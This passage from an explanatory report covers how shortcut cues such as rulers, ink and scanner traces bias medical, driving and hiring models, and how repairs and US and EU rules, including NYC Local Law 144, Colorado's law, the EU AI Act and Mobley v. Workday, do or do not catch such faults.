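| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 minutes |

Balancing alone produced almost all of the improvement and also raised the score on the standard test. The more complex methods had a clearer advantage on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.74 without a repair, 0.90 with balancing and 0.98 with balancing and distance correlation. A developer who has labels for the cue should start with balancing and add a penalty if tests still show a problem.

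All these methods need the cue labelled in advance. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, but rarely whether a photograph contains a ruler. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the labelling to about 20 images with the cue and 20 without. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a program labels every other image as having the cue or not, depending on which group's average list is more similar to its own. Further training then makes the lists more similar for images that share a diagnosis, especially when they come from the same patient and only one has the cue.

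On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the cue was a medical device such as a drain, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% without a repair. It rose to 71.0% when the researchers used the estimated labels to give rare groups more weight, and to 73.0% with the full method, so simple reweighting again accounted for most of the gain. Average accuracy also rose, from 63.9% to 80.0% with reweighting and 80.7% with the full method.

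The result for rulers on skin images is harder to interpret. The unrepaired classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and 0% accurate in its worst group. But 98.2% of the test images were benign, so it had probably labeled nearly everything benign, a problem caused more by the rarity of cancer than by rulers. Reweighting gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.6% and an average of 74.8%, and the full method gave 65.0% and 80.3%. The smallest group had only 27 images, so the difference between the two repairs could be about two melanomas. Neither repair improved the AUC, which was 0.863 without a repair and 0.848 with the full method.

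### When another cue takes over

If rulers and ink both predict cancer, a network penalized for using rulers can rely more on ink instead. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites an experiment in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports tests on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with ordinary training and 94.1% with a repair that used a hand-made list of the cues. Most methods that had to find the cues without labels scored between 23% and 32%. One, Sebra, reached 60.3%, but may have partly replaced one shortcut with the other. The loss of accuracy from a misleading background shrank from 8.3 to 3.8 points, while the loss from a misleading object grew from 10.1 to 14.8. The object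 figure varied by about 8 points between runs, so this is only suggestive. Another method reached 88.5% using only car-type labels on a separate set of images.

A model that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another, and a developer can detect the switch only by testing for the second shortcut too. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found in its recruiting tool, but the tool could still have used others. A repair sometimes reduces a bias it did not target. Editing hiring models' internal values also reduced a bias linked to colleges, but the researchers knew this only because they had tested for it.

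Researchers may be unable to name some of the cues a network uses. Bissoto and colleagues found that none of the seven artefacts they studied was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They suspected that the networks combined many weak cues or, more probably, used traces of the equipment too subtle for people to see.

Attia and Mukherjee's results show that fixing a known shortcut may do little for accuracy on other images. Their repaired network was much steadier when they swapped the background, but on 100 real images of darker-skinned patients from another collection its accuracy was 66%, against 64% without the repair. An unrepaired network trained on the full, unbalanced collection reached 82%, and adding repainted melanomas to that collection lowered the figure to 63%. The sample is small, but the repair did not bring the improvement on real patients that the background test had led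 one to expect.

### When to collect new data or abandon the model

New data are the better choice when the cue and the label always occur together, as in the COVID-19 collections that took nearly all their positive images from one source. Balancing repeats the exceptions, so it can't help when there are none, and exceptions made by pasting can introduce new cues. The new collection need not be large. Le and colleagues retrained their model's last layer on only 240 images, so a clinic could photograph a few dozen melanomas with a real colour chart beside them. Müller and Berens point to earlier evidence that a smaller dataset, chosen to avoid links between cue and label, can produce a model that works better elsewhere.

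Collecting new data is also preferable when the cue is spread across the whole image, like the traces a scanner leaves, and nobody can mark or edit it. Scanning sick and healthy patients on the same machines removes the link between scanner and diagnosis without anyone having to identify the traces.

Fitting a new last layer to a small, balanced dataset can help a developer decide whether to keep a network. If performance recovers on separate test images, the network has learned something useful about the disease. If performance stays near chance, as the hip-fracture model's did once the researchers had matched its patients, the developer needs a different network, better images or both. If a better network also fails on matched patients, the images may not contain enough information, and the project should stop.

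Changing the inputs can't fix a hiring model trained on unfair decisions. An employer that can't find a fairer target for the model to predict should abandon it.

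## Legal duties to check medical, driving and hiring systems

Legal duties to check these systems differ by field. Makers of medical software usually have to show evidence to an outside reviewer before they sell it. An American carmaker can sell lane centering without showing anyone test results. In most places, no law requires an employer to check whether a hiring model has learned from unfair decisions. Most hiring software goes into use without an outside check, although New York City requires one for some tools.

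### Medical software needs evidence before sale

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for diagnosing disease. Most AI devices get it through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires much more evidence.

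No general rule requires a test at a hospital that supplied no training data, or separate results by sex or skin tone. But the rules for several kinds of software that help radiologists find or diagnose disease require makers to test enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, including groups that differ in how staff took the images. This wording could cover portable X-ray machines, and arguably chest drains, but only if the maker or the reviewer thinks of them.

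The published evidence is often limited. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 126 described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. Ninety-three reported no testing at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. Makers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, so these figures cover only what a hospital could find out before buying.

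The FDA can also ask for evidence on how a device performs in particular patient groups after it goes on sale. In January 2024, it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to assess suspicious skin lesions, and required further testing in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies.

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation, but the rules don't require external validation for every product. For most software, the maker doesn't have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence either. In 2021, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 radiology products on the European market and found it for 36. The same group later found evidence for about two-thirds of products.

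### Cars: self-certification or type approval

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards. No federal standard specifies how reliably lane centering must detect lane lines, so the certification does not cover that reliability.

NHTSA's main powers apply after a car is sold. If it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall, though manufacturers usually start one themselves. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on during the crash or shortly before, but not near misses. The driver at Mountain View twice steered his car back before the fatal crash, and today the company would not have to report either event.

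European carmakers need type approval from a national authority, based on tests, before they can sell a model. United Nations Regulation 79, on steering, includes track tests of lane keeping and requires a warning once a driver has let go of the wheel for 15 seconds. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers newer systems that combine steering and speed control. It adds tests on public roads and requires makers to monitor their systems after sale and report safety problems to the authority.

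### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 has applied in New York City since July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and calculates impact ratios.

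The audit leaves out age and disability. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that used other employers' data, which is a weakness if a few paragraphs about the company can change a model's bias, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

Many tools fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply.

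*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. But an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, many employers also don't record applicants' race and sex, which an auditor needs to calculate the ratios.

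The city has done little to find violations. The state comptroller reviewed enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. That department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the law firm DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

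Illinois relies on liability instead of audits. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for employers there to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices but no audit. It lets courts consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test.

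### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and called for annual impact assessments. The state replaced the law before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new version drops both the duty of care and the assessments.

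The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers hiring software that has more than a trivial effect on the outcome, which is a wider scope than New York's. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such software and, if it rejects someone, describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days. A rejected applicant can ask for the data used and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

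None of this requires anyone to test the software for bias. A developer must tell employers about known limitations, but one that has never compared results for men and women may not know of any. The reviewer must not simply accept the software's answer, but a person reviewing one rejection can't see a pattern across thousands of them.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, but applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the court will divide the fault between developer and employer. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are exempt from the new duties.

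The start date of Colorado's AI law had not changed as of 20 November 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law. The attorney general published draft rules in October, and consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger ones.

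### The European AI Act's delayed duties

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Its makers will have to use suitable training and test data, look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination, and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that a notified body must assess, the date is 2 August 2028. Cars remain mostly under their own approval rules.

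The AI Act comes closer than the American laws to requiring a search for the faults in these cases, but it has two large gaps. Makers of hiring software will assess their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only listed use that can need an outside assessor. Also, a type of system already on the market when the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A company could therefore keep selling a biased tool from 2027 for years, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

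The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps with the kind of missing data that hampers audits in New York.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software began in California in 2023. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He says employers using Workday's software repeatedly rejected him, and that the software's recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

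The plaintiffs' main claim against Workday is disparate impact, which means a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday did not hire or reject the plaintiffs itself, so they also have to show that it is responsible. In July 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports. The ruling matters beyond Workday because one vendor's software may screen applicants for thousands of employers.

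On 16 May 2025, the court preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which let the plaintiffs invite other applicants over 40 to join. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday could later present evidence that the applicants' situations were too different for one case. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, which makes private lawsuits like this one more important.

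Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, while a California district court reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. The age claim is still before the court. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an employment lawyer's reading of the order of 6 March 2026, sums up the result as "not much, carry on". A motion to dismiss tests only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if everything they allege were true.

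Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply, a position the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that the three features at issue work differently, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of those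 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway, so a few hundred rejections reveal little about whether a feature made rejection more likely. A better test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants to similar jobs, with the feature on and off. The plaintiffs would need such evidence too, because a long series of rejections doesn't show discrimination.

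The court has decided only that the claims against Workday can proceed. It has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday is liable. It is unclear whether any of the three features uses deep learning. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Would the required checks have caught the known faults?

| Fault | Required check | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
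| Ink raises a melanoma network's scores | FDA or European device review | Only if someone compared lesions with and without ink |
| A car follows the wrong line at a worn highway exit | US self-certification | No, because no standard covers it |
| The same | European type approval | Unlikely, unless the test route had a similar exit |
| A hiring tool marks down the word "women's" | New York's bias audit | It could show a lower selection rate for women, but not the cause |
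| The same | Colorado's law from 2027 | No, because it requires no test |
| The same | AI Act from December 2027 | Probably, if the maker tests its own product thoroughly |

The network in the Heidelberg ink experiment got its market approval under Europe's older device rules. Today's rules are stricter, but they still don't name ink or rulers as things to test for, so a reviewer would have to ask for the comparison.

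European type approval would have given the Mountain View driver slightly more protection. Regulation 79's 15-second limit is much shorter than the three minutes his car allowed, but the car reached the barrier in less than six seconds. If he had let go of the wheel just before the error, the warning would still have come too late.

New York's law might not have covered Amazon's recruiting tool. Recruiters reportedly never relied on its recommendations alone, so Amazon could have argued that the tool did not influence hiring decisions enough for the law to apply. Amazon found the problem itself, before any of these hiring laws existed.

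### How much testing to require before use

Stricter testing before sale would protect people who can't check a system themselves. A patient doesn't know that ink affected a score, and a rejected applicant never sees how the software ranked the others. Some of the missing tests also take little work, such as comparing images with and without ink or swapping the names on résumés.

Other tests, such as the Australian melanoma study and the Swedish mammography trial, take years, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. Small companies may also be unable to afford such tests, which would leave the market to a few large companies.

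Businesses make a similar argument about the hiring rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks Colorado for at least twelve months to comply and complains that the state has published no estimate of the costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber represents the companies that would pay, but the complaint is reasonable, because nobody can weigh costs against benefits without estimates of both. The European Union gave similar reasons for its own delay, saying that technical standards were late and compliance was proving more expensive than expected.

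Delaying a system can also harm people, because human errors continue in the meantime. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it, so a rule that kept the software out of clinics for another year would probably have led to missed cancers. Human recruiters discriminate too, so delaying a fairer tool exposes applicants to their bias for longer.

This argument depends on the new system being better, and often only a test can show that. The Australian clinics would have lost little if the melanoma network had been delayed, since it did not do much better than guessing there.

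Whether a test is worth doing therefore depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic tool prevents 40 missed cancers a year on average, but has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would cause 100 missed cancers before anyone noticed. A test that detects the fault 80% of the time would prevent 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 missed cancers on average. If the test takes three months, the delay leads to 10 missed cancers, so the test is worth doing. If it takes six months, the delay leads to 20, and it would be better to release the tool and monitor it closely. Adding ink or a ruler to stored images takes days, so a regulator could require that test with almost no delay.

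Monitoring after release is a reasonable substitute for checks before release only where failures come to light. A crash usually leaves a wreck and a data log, so recalls can work for cars, although only after the first victims have been harmed. But nobody may ever connect a missed melanoma to the software, and discrimination in hiring can be even harder to detect. More than three years after Mobley sued Workday, the company says the data in the case don't include the applicants' ages.
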